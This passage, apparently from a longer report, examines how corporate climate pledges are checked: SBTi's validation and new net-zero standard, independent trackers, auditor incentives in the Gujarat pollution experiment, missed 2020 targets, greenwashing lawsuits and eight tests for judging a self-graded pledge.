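SBTi approval rules out some of the weakest pledges, because an approved target must cover the required emissions and be steep enough under one of SBTi's methods. SBTi's next standard also drops scope 3 targets based on emissions per unit of economic value, which a company might meet by raising prices. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) explains that no science-based pathway existed for such measures.

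Approval doesn't establish that the company has accurate emissions data or a workable plan. The new standard, published in June, makes a transition plan compulsory, but SBTi will check only that the plan contains the required elements and won't assess its quality or feasibility (SBTi, 2026).

Lack of approval can also mislead. SBTi won't approve targets for most companies that extract oil, gas or coal until it finishes its methods for them, so an oil company's absence from SBTi's list doesn't show how ambitious the company is.

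At the end of 2025, 9,764 companies had approved targets, 40% more than a year earlier, and 2,325 of them had approved net-zero targets. Another 2,589 had only committed to setting a target. More than half of the companies with approved targets were small and medium-sized businesses or financial institutions. The other 4,299 were larger companies outside finance, so 4,299 is a better measure than 9,764 of what big industry has promised.

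### When commitments lapsed

SBTi gives companies 24 months to submit a target after they commit to setting one. In 2024 it marked the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, as removed. SBTi was applying a compliance policy it had introduced in January 2023, though edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* described the companies as retracting their commitments. Nearly 60% had shorter-term targets in place, so many of them hadn't given up on cutting emissions.

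SBTi deserves credit for enforcing this deadline against some well-known companies, which could otherwise have advertised their commitments indefinitely. But the deadline was only for submitting a target, and a company could meet it without cutting its emissions. SBTi had no comparable procedure for companies that submitted a target on time and then failed to reach the target.

Outsiders can now see more of this on SBTi's public list. SBTi's *Forging the Next Chapter* (2025) introduced more status labels for commitments and targets, and guidance on the reviews companies must carry out every five years. Both took effect in December 2025.

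### Criticism of SBTi's fees and governance

Companies pay SBTi Services to check their targets. According to SBTi Services' *Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024), any profits go to the parent charity, which writes the standards. The charity therefore has a financial reason to attract more applicants, which it can do by making its standards easier to meet. As a safeguard, SBTi Services applies the charity's rules, and an independent Technical Council approves changes to them, such as the one in April 2026. This protects individual decisions better than the general level of the standards, because the charity benefits from a popular standard whoever checks the targets.

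Complaints about SBTi's governance predate its current structure. In 2021 Bill Baue, a former member of SBTi's technical advisory group, called the initiative "self-serving" and its process opaque. *Science based target is business's favorite new climate change catchphrase* (Barrett, 2021) reported that SBTi rejected this, although Alberto Carrillo Pineda of SBTi admitted that it had room for improvement.

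A more serious dispute followed in April 2024, when SBTi's trustees announced plans to let companies use certificates, including carbon credits, against scope 3 emissions. Some SBTi staff objected, and SBTi then said its existing standards had not changed. According to *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), an analysis for the NewClimate Institute, the new standard doesn't let companies meet their targets with offsets, so the process withstood pressure on at least that question.

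The fullest outside review, *Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026), is fairly positive. It examined SBTi and four other standard-setters for Oxford Net Zero, a university research group, and found clear systems for managing conflicts of interest and a separation between raising money and writing standards. But at several organisations the researchers had trouble tracing how consultation responses had affected the final rules, and formal ways to evaluate the boards were largely missing. The review covered structures and procedures, so it can't show whether a particular standard is too lenient.

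### What the new standard requires

SBTi's new Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which takes effect in February 2027, requires more checking of results than the old one. Its strictest rules apply to large companies everywhere and medium-sized ones in high-income countries. These companies must get at least limited assurance of their baseline emissions from an outside party.

All companies must set targets covering about five years and report every year on each target separately, including their actions and any obstacles. A company may publish a combined headline figure, but it can't use that figure to hide a weak result on one target. It must recalculate its baseline when changes such as a merger or a sale alter the baseline emissions of any scope by 5% or more, and publish the reasons. If a significant change means a target no longer meets the standard, the company must revise and resubmit it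 and explain why. These rules would catch some of the quiet revisions described earlier, although the company can wait until its next report to explain them.

The biggest change comes at the end of the five years. The company must calculate its own progress on each target. If it falls under the stricter rules, it must also have a reviewer assure the data and calculations. A validation body recognised by SBTi then checks whether the company has met the standard, and SBTi can publish the results. The company still does the first grading, but it can no longer remain in good standing if it stops mentioning the target, as 320 companies did with their 2020 emissions targets.

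Under the draft method that SBTi (2026) released for comment, a company meets an emissions target if its emissions in the target year are at or below the limit, regardless of its emissions in the years before. That suits the furniture maker, which will make most of its cut when it replaces its boilers. But a company could also meet its target because its biggest factory was closed for repairs that year.

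A company that misses its target doesn't automatically lose its place. SBTi expects "best efforts", meaning the company must use the means within its control, explain the barriers and describe how it is dealing with them. It can then set a new target. SBTi plans to require some minimum progress first, but the June text doesn't specify the level, which will be set in a later manual. Until SBTi publishes it, outsiders can't tell how far short a company can fall before it fails.

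The new target starts from the company's latest emissions. Suppose the furniture maker's boilers and lorries emit 100,000 tonnes in 2025, and it plans a straight line to zero in 2050. It must cut 4,000 tonnes a year, which gives a limit of 80,000 in 2030. The table compares what happens if it meets that target with what happens if it makes no cuts before 2030, assuming that SBTi lets it continue and that it keeps to the line afterwards:

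| Tonnes | Meets the 2030 target | No cuts before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2030 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly cut required after 2030 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Limit in 2035 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Total emissions, 2025 to 2050 | 1.25 million | 1.5 million |

As SBTi says, a company that falls behind faces steeper cuts later, but those cuts only get it to zero on time. They don't make up for the extra 250,000 tonnes, and the draft method explicitly leaves past cumulative emissions out of the calculation. SBTi recommends but doesn't require that companies buy carbon removals after a miss, and the removals don't count as progress.

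There is a reasonable case for this leniency. SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, writes in the standard's foreword that companies had set targets in good faith and then met obstacles they didn't fully control, such as suppliers' decisions and technology that wasn't yet available. Automatic expulsion could also deter honest companies from setting difficult goals. But any company could use "best efforts" as an excuse, since it describes its own barriers. The standard limits this risk a little by letting barriers affect how a company describes its result but not the calculation of progress.

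The first compulsory results are years away, because approvals under the new standard begin in early 2027 and most five-year targets set under it will end in the early 2030s. Companies that already have 2030 targets can use parts of the new system before then.

### What the trackers judge

Pledge trackers assess companies whether or not they apply. The Net Zero Tracker checks what the world's largest listed companies have published about their net-zero targets for certain features, including coverage of all greenhouse gases and all three emissions scopes, an interim target, a published plan and regular progress reports. In the 2025 edition, Straub and colleagues found that only 90 of 1,245 company targets (about 7%) met all the criteria. Volunteers can apply fixed criteria like these to thousands of organisations, and anyone can repeat the check. But a company can meet every criterion without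 doing anything to reach its target.

The Transition Pathway Initiative rates the company behind the target in two ways. One rating scores management practices by level, starting with acknowledging climate change as a business issue. Since the period that Dietz and Hastreiter studied, the initiative has added a top level for transition planning, which includes whether a company is aligning its capital spending with its climate goals. The other rating compares the company's current and planned emissions per unit of output with an industry benchmark. A steelmaker that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and plans to reach 1.6 by 2030 would not meet a benchmark of 1.5, however good its management score.

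The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, from the NewClimate Institute, is the most detailed of the three and covers the fewest companies. Its analysts study each company's strategy and rate its transparency and integrity separately. Under the method in NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility* (2025), they examine how the company discloses its emissions, what targets it has set, and whether it is making the main changes its industry needs. For targets and industry changes, they judge the company's promises and achievements by separate criteria. The Monitor comes closest to an outside grade, but it depends more on the analysts' judgement, and another team might weigh the same evidence differently.

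| Checker | What it judges | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| SBTi | Whether a target fits an approved method | The quality of the plan |
| Net Zero Tracker | Whether a published target has certain features | How hard the target is for that company |
| Transition Pathway Initiative | Management practices, and emissions intensity against a benchmark | Good practices the company doesn't publish |
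| Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor | The substance of one company's strategy | Companies outside its small sample |

### Why their verdicts disagree

By the end of 2025, SBTi had approved targets for about a third of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. That is more than 600 companies, yet only 90 net-zero targets met the Net Zero Tracker's criteria. The two counts mostly cover different promises. Many of the targets SBTi approves run for only five to ten years, and a company can have a well-designed target for 2030 and a vague one for 2050.

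The furniture maker could easily get four different verdicts. Suppose it has an approved target of 42% by 2030 and a net-zero pledge for 2050, but hasn't published a plan or set aside any money for new boilers. SBTi could have correctly approved the 2030 target under the older standard, which required no formal transition plan. The Net Zero Tracker would mark down the 2050 pledge because the plan is missing. The Transition Pathway Initiative could give the company credit for its target and emissions data but none for its capital spending. An analyst at the Monitor might notice that the company intends to meet the 2030 target mainly by buying energy certificates, and rate its integrity as poor. An investor who averaged these verdicts would lose the most useful information, that the company has a respectable target but hasn't set aside money to meet it.

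Validators and trackers also see different evidence. A company gives SBTi some information that it doesn't have to publish, such as its projected electricity use, while trackers rely on public documents. A tracker will therefore underrate a good company that publishes little, and may overrate a company that publishes a lot of polished material, especially if the tracker only checks whether a document exists.

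Some disagreements arise because assessors apply different standards. SBTi approved 2030 and 2050 targets from Shein, the ultra-fast fashion company, as aligned with 1.5°C. That put Shein in the same category as H&M Group, although Hans and Mooldijk, analysts at NewClimate, see substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' strategies. Both judgements can be correct, because SBTi checked whether each company's targets met its minimum criteria, while Hans and Mooldijk assessed the whole strategy. A shopper who saw the same label on both companies couldn't tell from it that their strategies differed.

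Hans and Mooldijk expect the new standard to produce more cases like this, because companies can choose between several kinds of target. For scope 3, a company can promise to cut emissions or to increase the share of its suppliers that have their own targets. They know of little evidence that supplier targets work. They also worry that SBTi will mainly recruit companies and no longer identify the leaders. *Intent to integrity* (Hans, 2026) proposes a separate "gold standard" for companies that go beyond the minimum. This seems better than using one label for both purposes, because a basic label could recruit thousands of companies while a more demanding one identified the few that lead.

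### Who pays the checker?

Unlike the three trackers, SBTi charges the companies it reviews. Under the new standard, a company must also find, and normally pay for, its own assurance provider. A reviewer who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. It is hard to measure how much this matters in climate reporting, because usually nobody repeats the reviewer's work.

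Researchers did repeat it in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study of ordinary industrial pollution. The state required certain plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system, and for the other the researchers made several changes:

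- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so an honest report didn't cost an auditor any income.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon after the original visit (back-checks).
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing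 bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their emissions, by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the usual system. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of climate pledges can offer, because the plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The changes plausibly reinforce each other. Random assignment and central payment remove most of what an auditor gains from a false report, and back-checks make it more likely that someone notices one. If back-checks had been the only change, auditors might still have feared losing clients. Central payment alone might have let them skip the measurements and invent the numbers.

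Two differences limit what this implies for climate pledges. First, Gujarat's regulator could punish or even close plants that broke a legal limit, so a truthful audit could lead to a penalty. Second, an engineer can remeasure the particulates in a chimney the following week, but a company calculates most of its carbon emissions from fuel bills, suppliers' data and estimates. A second reviewer could still repeat those calculations from the original records, and would probably find the kind of errors that changed the furniture maker's baseline.

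SBTi could copy much of the arrangement by adding a fixed amount for assurance to its existing fee, assigning reviewers by lottery and paying a second reviewer to repeat a sample of the checks. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015, so the idea can work outside an experiment. But the plants there had to be audited, while a company that dislikes SBTi's reviewers can leave and go back to grading itself.

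## What happens to a company that misses its target?

A company that grades itself also decides how to report a miss. Jiang and colleagues studied the 88 companies that had told CDP they missed an emissions target for 2020. Most were far less open about the miss elsewhere, and hardly anyone outside the companies responded.

### Who finds out

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. In these reports, 26 companies (a third) acknowledged the miss and 52 didn't. Only 16 of the 26 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed", while the other ten left readers to compare the target with the result.

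Press releases were even more one-sided. All twelve companies that issued one about the outcome of a 2020 target had met the target, and all got media coverage.

The researchers searched two news databases for headlines about environmental targets and their outcomes, then checked the results by hand. They found articles about the outcome for 48 of the 633 companies that met their targets (8%), three of the 88 that missed them (3%) and none of the 320 whose targets disappeared. A headline search overlooks articles that mention a miss further down, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. More companies got coverage for announcing a 2020 target (89) than for its outcome (51).

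### How investors and rating agencies responded

Investors and rating agencies don't depend on newspapers, so Jiang and colleagues also looked for responses from them. They calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements don't explain, over three days around each of three events: CDP's release of the 2020 results to investors on 11 October 2021, a failed company's publication of its sustainability report, and media coverage of an outcome. They also checked for unusually heavy trading.

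For the other responses they used difference-in-differences, with the successful companies as the comparison group.

| Response | Measure | After a miss | After announcing a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Three-day abnormal return | No clear change | No clear change |
| Shareholder pressure | Environmental proposals at US companies | No clear change | No clear change |
| Media sentiment | Scores from 0 to 100 for environmental news | No clear change | Better long-term score |
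| Environmental rating | Scores from two agencies, MSCI and Asset4 | No clear change | Better at both |

These tests could have missed a modest penalty. Only 16 of the failed companies were American, which is very few for a study of shareholder proposals. The data also ended in 2021, soon after CDP released the results, so a rating change that came a year later wouldn't show up.

Jiang and colleagues considered some innocent explanations for the lack of response, but none accounted for it. Outsiders might have reacted earlier, when companies reported falling behind. They might have forgiven companies that had ambitious targets or were hit by the pandemic, or they might not care about emissions in industries that emit little. But companies that missed unambitious targets did get lower environmental scores from MSCI than companies that succeeded. That is a sensible response to a miss, and it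 suggests that at least one rating agency sometimes considers outcomes.

### The price of admitting a miss

FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear were the three companies whose missed targets made the news. All three are large and had plainly admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the miss in the headline. After adjusting for market movements, FedEx's shares fell 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8% from the day before the article to ten days after. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year.

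Two share prices over two weeks are weak evidence, because other bad news in that period could have had the same effect. Across all the companies with media coverage, the researchers found no significant reaction within three days. But the cases do suggest that if journalists learn of a miss only when a company admits it, they may punish honest companies while those that hide their failures escape.

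If people learned of misses only from the press, a noticed miss would have to hurt a company more than 29 times as much as announcing helps it, as in the earlier calculation. Investors could read the results in CDP's data, but the researchers also found no reaction to that release, so the people with access either didn't look or didn't much mind.

Whether a miss gets noticed depends a lot on the company's own wording, which the average of 3 in 88 doesn't show. Journalists covered three of the 16 companies that plainly admitted a miss and none of the other 72. If a noticed miss costs €40 million, as in the earlier example, a plain admission costs €7.5 million on average and a vague report costs nothing. Company size may explain part of the difference, but a manager deciding how to word the report would still see little reason to be frank.

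Candour benefits other companies, which makes the problem worse. FedEx said it had struggled partly because sustainable aviation fuel was scarce. News and trade articles then discussed the shortage, and companies with similar targets could learn from that. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions results on set dates, as they do with earnings, which would make it easier to notice when a company said nothing.

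### Publicity helps, but disclosure laws may not

Companies that journalists watched more closely did somewhat better. The researchers split the companies by how much coverage their greenhouse gas emissions received between 2017 and 2019. In the half with more coverage, 64% met their targets, compared with 58% in the other half, and slightly fewer targets disappeared. Failures and disappearances were also rarer in countries with a freer press. Jiang and colleagues think outside monitoring may help explain this. Well-known companies may also have more money and staff to spend on their targets.

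The results for regulation look worse. Companies were more likely to let their targets disappear in countries that required environmental disclosure (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). The same was true in countries with carbon pricing, which makes companies pay for their emissions through a tax or trading scheme. About a third of companies there let their targets disappear, compared with fewer than a quarter elsewhere.

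The same two explanations apply to both kinds of rule. Companies under pressure may be dropping targets to avoid admitting a miss, much as some companies leave the stock market to escape financial regulators, or companies elsewhere may be claiming weaker successes. The data don't show which is right. It is also hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of rule, because many countries, particularly in the European Union, have both. But the disclosure laws evidently didn't make companies say how each target had ended. A law that required this would stop companies from dropping targets silently, and the results aren't evidence against such a law.

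### When a pledge goes to court

Consumer and securities laws generally punish misleading statements, and a company that misses a target hasn't necessarily made one. Two recent cases on climate pledges concerned what the companies had said when they made the pledges, years before the deadlines.

In 2021 the French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and advertised its "ambition" to become carbon neutral by 2050. Three environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the company had misled consumers. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), the judges held that consumers would take the claim as a concrete commitment whether or not the company called it an ambition. They objected that TotalEnergies had relied on its own scenario for reaching carbon neutrality without telling consumers, but they didn't assess whether its plan would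 work. Bloomberg Law's *TotalEnergies Gets Court Rebuke for Misleading Net Zero Vow* (2025) reported that the company also hadn't told consumers it was still increasing its oil and gas production.

The groups had challenged 44 communications, and the court found three of them misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). TotalEnergies had to pay €8,000 to each group and €15,000 towards their legal costs, €39,000 in all. Losing the whole case wouldn't have cost TotalEnergies much more, since each group had asked for €10,000 in compensation (Paris Judicial Court, 2025). A loss of that size would not deter a company from making a pledge worth €10 million to it, even if it were certain to be caught.

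The rest of the order had more force, and it brought more publicity than most missed targets get. Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025) reported that the company had to remove the misleading statements and link to the judgment on its website for 180 days, or pay up to €20,000 a day.

An Australian court reached the opposite result in February 2026. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder group, had sued the gas company Santos over a "Net Zero Roadmap". Santos said it had a clear and credible plan to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. ACCR argued that Santos left out important assumptions, including its reliance on expanded carbon capture and storage.

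Under Australian law, a statement about the future is misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for making it. The court found that Santos had such grounds, as Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACCR v Santos*. It accepted fairly preliminary research on the future hydrogen market and considered the years of expert advice and internal review behind the targets. The judge also thought reasonable investors would understand that a roadmap is uncertain and wouldn't assume Santos had analysed a range of future scenarios in detail.

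The companies' audiences help explain why the word "roadmap" helped Santos when the word "ambition" didn't protect TotalEnergies. TotalEnergies was addressing households that might buy its electricity or fuel, while Santos was addressing investors, whom the judge expected to know that long-term plans depend on markets and regulation.

ACCR has appealed. Its chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, said the judgment set the bar for climate commitments well below what investors expect, according to Capital Brief's *ACCR to appeal Federal Court judgment on Santos ruling*. If the reasoning stands, a company that sets a target on reasonable grounds and misses it ten years later is probably safe, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the result. That seems fair to honest companies, and it gives every company a reason to keep good records of how it chose its targets.

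Courts are too slow and expensive to check many pledges. The Paris case took three and a half years, and the Australian case took four and a half. The Australian court also ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs, which may discourage other small organisations from suing.

### Europe's rule on future claims

Since 27 September 2026, the EU has required companies that advertise pledges about future environmental performance to base them on a plan that an independent expert has verified, according to Valk (2026) in *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*. The requirement comes from a directive on "Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition", which also covers companies from outside the EU that sell to EU consumers, as A&O Shearman's *Green claims under the microscope* points out.

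Suppose the furniture maker wants to print "30% lower emissions by 2030" on its chairs. It would need a verified plan, and an expert who found no money set aside for new boilers would have good reason to object. In the payoff example, this check reduces what a bluffer can gain from announcing a pledge, without relying on someone to notice the miss years later. A company with a real plan loses only the cost of the check.

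The directive covers only claims made to consumers, as Debevoise's *Preparing for the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) explains. The furniture maker could therefore leave the pledge off its chairs and keep it in its report to investors. The rules have applied for only ten weeks, so it is too early to tell whether companies will respond by improving their plans or removing their claims.

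### Linking pay to the target

A company can also penalise its own executives for a miss. Bonuses already tend to shrink after missed earnings targets, and in principle companies could do the same for missed emissions targets. The advantage is that the loss would fall on the people who decide whether to buy the equipment needed to meet the target.

The effect of linking pay to a target depends largely on how much pay is at stake. Suppose the furniture maker's chief executive can earn a bonus of €1 million, of which 10% depends on the emissions target and the rest on profit. Missing the target costs the chief executive €100,000. If buying new boilers would cut the profit part by €150,000, the chief executive earns €50,000 more by missing the target.

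Linking bonuses to a target also has the weaknesses of self-grading. If the board accepts the company's own figures, or lowers the target a year before the deadline, executives can collect the bonus without making the promised cut. Executives who stand to lose money have an extra reason to ask for an easier target or a more generous baseline.

### Do penalties make companies say less?

The main objection to all these penalties is that companies will avoid them by promising less or by not publishing their promises. Australian legislators seem to have taken a similar concern seriously. When they made climate reporting compulsory, they reduced companies' liability for the first three years. Ordinary liability applies again for financial years that start after 2027.

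Banks offer some evidence of what companies do when public climate goals become risky. *State of the Banking Transition 2025* (Brochard, Diaz Puerto et al., 2025) scored large banks on their published climate policies. Among the 26 banks also assessed a year earlier, 95% of the scores hadn't changed. But some banks had withdrawn or weakened their net-zero commitments, replacing words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration". Others had added exceptions to their fossil fuel policies without explaining when they would grant them. Wells Fargo went furthest, abandoning its targets and taking its climate disclosures offline.

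Several banks, however, explained their methods more fully, and among banks that already had industry-specific targets, the average number of industries covered rose from 5.9 to 6.5. On this evidence, banks weakened their language more than they reduced their targets.

This tests the objection only indirectly, because the banks were mainly responding to political pressure in the United States, not the risk of being sued over a miss. Still, it shows that a company can retain a goal while making it harder for outsiders to hold the company to it. The goal may still help managers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company met it.

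A company that removes its emissions target could also lose shareholders. Georgia Hall of the fund manager Maple-Brown Abbott told Climate Action 100+ that many investors use these targets to decide which companies their funds may hold. She was warning of a risk, not reporting that investors had sold shares.

The objection applies most strongly to penalties for the miss itself. In the earlier example, an honest company with a 30% chance of missing its goal stayed silent because it faced an expected penalty of €6 million. Under the test in the Santos case, the same company would owe nothing if it had reasonable grounds for its target and reported the result truthfully. Penalties for baseless promises and hidden results would deter bluffers with much less harm to honest companies, although these may still worry about the cost of defending themselves.

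### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Penalties also have little force if a company can escape them by leaving the group that imposes them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, convened by the UN in 2021, asked its members to set targets for cutting the emissions linked to their lending and investments. At its peak, its nearly 150 members held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to The Edge Singapore.

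Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, and the other five largest US banks followed within weeks. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Jessop, 2025). Banks in Canada, Japan, Australia, Britain and Switzerland then left.

The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. It turned requirements into recommendations and renamed its "guidelines" as "guidance", according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), but banks kept leaving. When Barclays left in August 2025, it said the alliance had lost too many global banks to support Barclays' transition. Each departure had made membership less valuable to the banks that stayed. In October the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body, and it closed immediately.

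A voluntary group can't enforce a penalty that its members would rather leave than accept. For the big US banks, staying had become worse than leaving, so the threat of expulsion gave them no reason to comply. Stricter rules would probably have driven members out sooner.

The closure may have changed less than the headlines suggested. A 2024 study published by the European Central Bank found that joining this and similar alliances had made a negligible difference to progress on climate goals, according to a Climate Home article reposted by changemakr.asia. But UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, says its guidance helped banks set more than 500 industry-specific targets, and that guidance is still available.

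Most of the banks that left said they would keep their own targets. In early 2025 all of the six largest US banks except Wells Fargo still had theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, though the environmental group considered those targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

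## What should an outsider check before trusting a self-graded pledge?

Outsiders usually can't make a company keep its pledge, but they can decide how much to rely on it. The record of climate and plastics targets suggests eight tests for this, and outsiders can apply most of them on the day a company announces a goal.

| Test | Question to ask | The pledge fails if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
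| 1. The company fixed the pass mark in advance | Would two strangers agree, at the deadline, on whether it had met the goal? | The company can choose the measure, baseline or method after seeing the result | Moderate: recalculated accounts and individual cases |
| 2. The goal measures a result, not only an activity | Could the company do all it promised and leave the harm unchanged? | It could, and it offers no evidence that the activity works | Fairly strong, for a few activities |
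| 3. The goal covers the main source of harm | What share of the harm does it cover? | The largest source is missing without a stated reason | Mostly logic: it shows what a kept promise would be worth |
| 4. Near-term steps have people and money | Who is responsible, with what resources, and what is due this year? | Nobody is responsible, or the first step has no funding | Moderate to weak: mostly correlations |
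| 5. Old versions and all changes are public | Can a reader find the original goal and a dated reason for each change? | Readers need an outside archive to discover a change | Strong on the problem, untested as a remedy |
| 6. Every goal gets a published verdict, misses included | When and where will the company publish the outcome? | That date passes in silence | Strong, but mostly from targets for one year |
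| 7. Someone independent, with access, can check the verdict | Who chooses and pays the checker, and what can they see and publish? | The company controls the evidence or the publication | Strongest: a randomised experiment, in another field |
| 8. Failure or withdrawal costs something, and the company stated its exit conditions beforehand | What would the company lose, and when may it withdraw? | It loses nothing, or first names the condition when it withdraws | Weak: penalties are too rare to study well |

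Researchers have shown that companies drop targets without saying so, pick flattering methods and leave out large sources of emissions. Several of the ratings are modest because few studies show that companies that avoid these faults deliver more of what they pledge.

Adding up the passes and treating six out of eight as a good score would be a mistake, because failing one check can make a pass on another meaningless. An independent checker has nothing to check if the company publishes no verdict, and a company with a vague pass mark can publish a glowing verdict on almost any result. A failed check doesn't prove bad faith, since a small company may be unable to afford an outside reviewer, but it does mean the outsider needs other evidence before relying on the pledge.

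### Is the goal worth meeting?

A pass mark is fixed only if the company has settled how it will measure the result as well as the number it must reach. In one study, stricter rules for counting electricity nearly doubled the share of companies rated behind schedule, though the companies had done nothing differently. A company that hasn't committed to a method can therefore sometimes choose one that gives it a better grade. It can still change the pass mark for a good reason, such as the sale of a factory, if it published its rule for recalculating before it knew the result.

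The EU's rule on environmental advertising similarly requires the plan behind a claim to be detailed and realistic, and to contain clear, objective and verifiable public commitments, according to the law firm De Brauw (2026).

A goal should also name the result the company wants, because a company can complete an activity without producing that result. Some banks cut their lending to high emitters without lowering the borrowers' emissions, and many of the energy certificates companies bought probably changed nothing. These findings cover only two types of activity, and others may work well.

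Activity goals are still useful, since the furniture maker controls whether it replaces its boilers but not whether the winter is cold. Watson (2026) explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that a company can now set its scope 1 target as a plan for replacing equipment, if the plan follows science-based milestones or a carbon budget. The new standard also limits what companies may claim afterwards. According to Hans and Mooldijk, a company can claim an emissions reduction only for a change in its own physical emissions, and must describe any support for action across a whole industry as a contribution to the wider system.

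An outsider can check whether a goal covers the main source of harm largely through arithmetic. A carmaker that promises only clean factories leaves out the exhaust from the cars it sells. Even an approved target may fail this test. Hans and Mooldijk found a clause in SBTi's new standard that could let some companies exclude emissions from the use of their products. The test helps an outsider judge how much a pledge would be worth if kept, but not how likely the company is to keep it.

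### Is the company acting on it?

The best early signs that a company is acting on a pledge are a person responsible for it, a budget and a step due within a year. Dietz and Hastreiter found that some demanding management practices improved around the time companies adopted net-zero targets, but few studies have tracked the spending. The main argument for this test is that an outsider can't tell from emissions figures alone whether a company has ordered new boilers.

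SBTi's new standard requires formal approval of targets at the highest level of the company, according to Watson. This makes it harder for a sustainability department to promise something without the finance department knowing, but a board can approve a target without approving any spending. Companies may have good reasons to keep exact budgets private, so a named executive, a rough number of staff and a funded milestone for this year would be enough to pass this check.

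Most of the evidence on publishing changes and verdicts shows what happens when companies don't. Tatlow found that companies bury changes, and Jiang and colleagues found that companies let targets disappear. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies that keep a public change history keep more of their pledges. But a change history takes so little effort that a company's refusal to keep one is a warning sign.

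A pledge should set a due date for the verdict on whether it was kept. Otherwise, the company can always say its review is still under way. The new SBTi standard requires companies to complete an assessment within 12 months of the end of the target period, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A company that gives no verdict by the due date fails this check, but the outsider should still record the outcome as unknown, because the company may have met the target.

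### Can anyone contradict the company?

Independent checking has the best evidence behind it. Duflo and colleagues found that changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat made their reports more truthful and reduced pollution. The effect would probably be smaller in a voluntary scheme, which has no regulator to punish companies.

The experiment suggests checking the terms of the review, not just the reviewer's name. Even a review by a famous accounting firm would be inadequate if the company could limit what the firm saw or stop it from publishing a disagreement. The European Outdoor Group, a trade body, says that verification of pledges advertised to consumers in the EU must be regular and open to the public.

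There is much less evidence that penalties make companies more likely to keep their pledges, because companies that miss their targets are rarely penalized. The payoff example gives a reason to expect penalties would work, but the collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how easily companies can escape them.

Exit conditions are useful even without a penalty. Suppose the furniture maker says in 2020 that it will drop its target only if the price of electric boilers doubles. If it drops the target in 2027, an outsider can check whether the price doubled. If the company first mentions boiler prices on the day it withdraws, the outsider can't easily tell whether they are the reason or an excuse.

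### How do the tests compare with published lists?

In 2022 a group of 17 experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General set out what a credible net-zero pledge by a company, city or region should contain. The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) has five principles, covering ambition, integrity, transparency, credibility and fairness, and ten recommendations. These overlap with most of the eight tests:

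- A company needs interim targets every five years, covering its whole value chain.
- It should publish a plan that shows how its capital spending and executives' pay fit its targets.
- Each year it should report its progress and explain any changes to the plan, and independent reviewers should verify the emissions cuts it reports.
- It can claim to have achieved net zero only after meeting its long-term target and balancing what remains with permanent removals.
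- Alliances should have an open process for removing members that don't keep their commitments, after first trying to bring them into line.

The group also found that only half of the largest listed companies with net-zero commitments showed how the target fitted into their corporate strategy. This supports checking early whether a company has assigned people and money to its pledge.

Some of the UN group's demands go beyond the eight tests. The group says a company must not invest in new fossil fuel supply or lobby against climate policy, and must treat workers and communities fairly. These demands concern whether a company is helping to solve climate change, and a company could ignore them and still keep a narrow promise about its own emissions. But lobbying against climate policy is also a reason to doubt the promise itself, because a company that expects to meet a costly target would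 often benefit from a law that held its competitors to the same standard.

The UN group relied on existing standards, consultations and its members' judgement, and the members didn't necessarily agree on every point. The overlap is reassuring, but it isn't separate evidence that companies that pass these tests deliver more.

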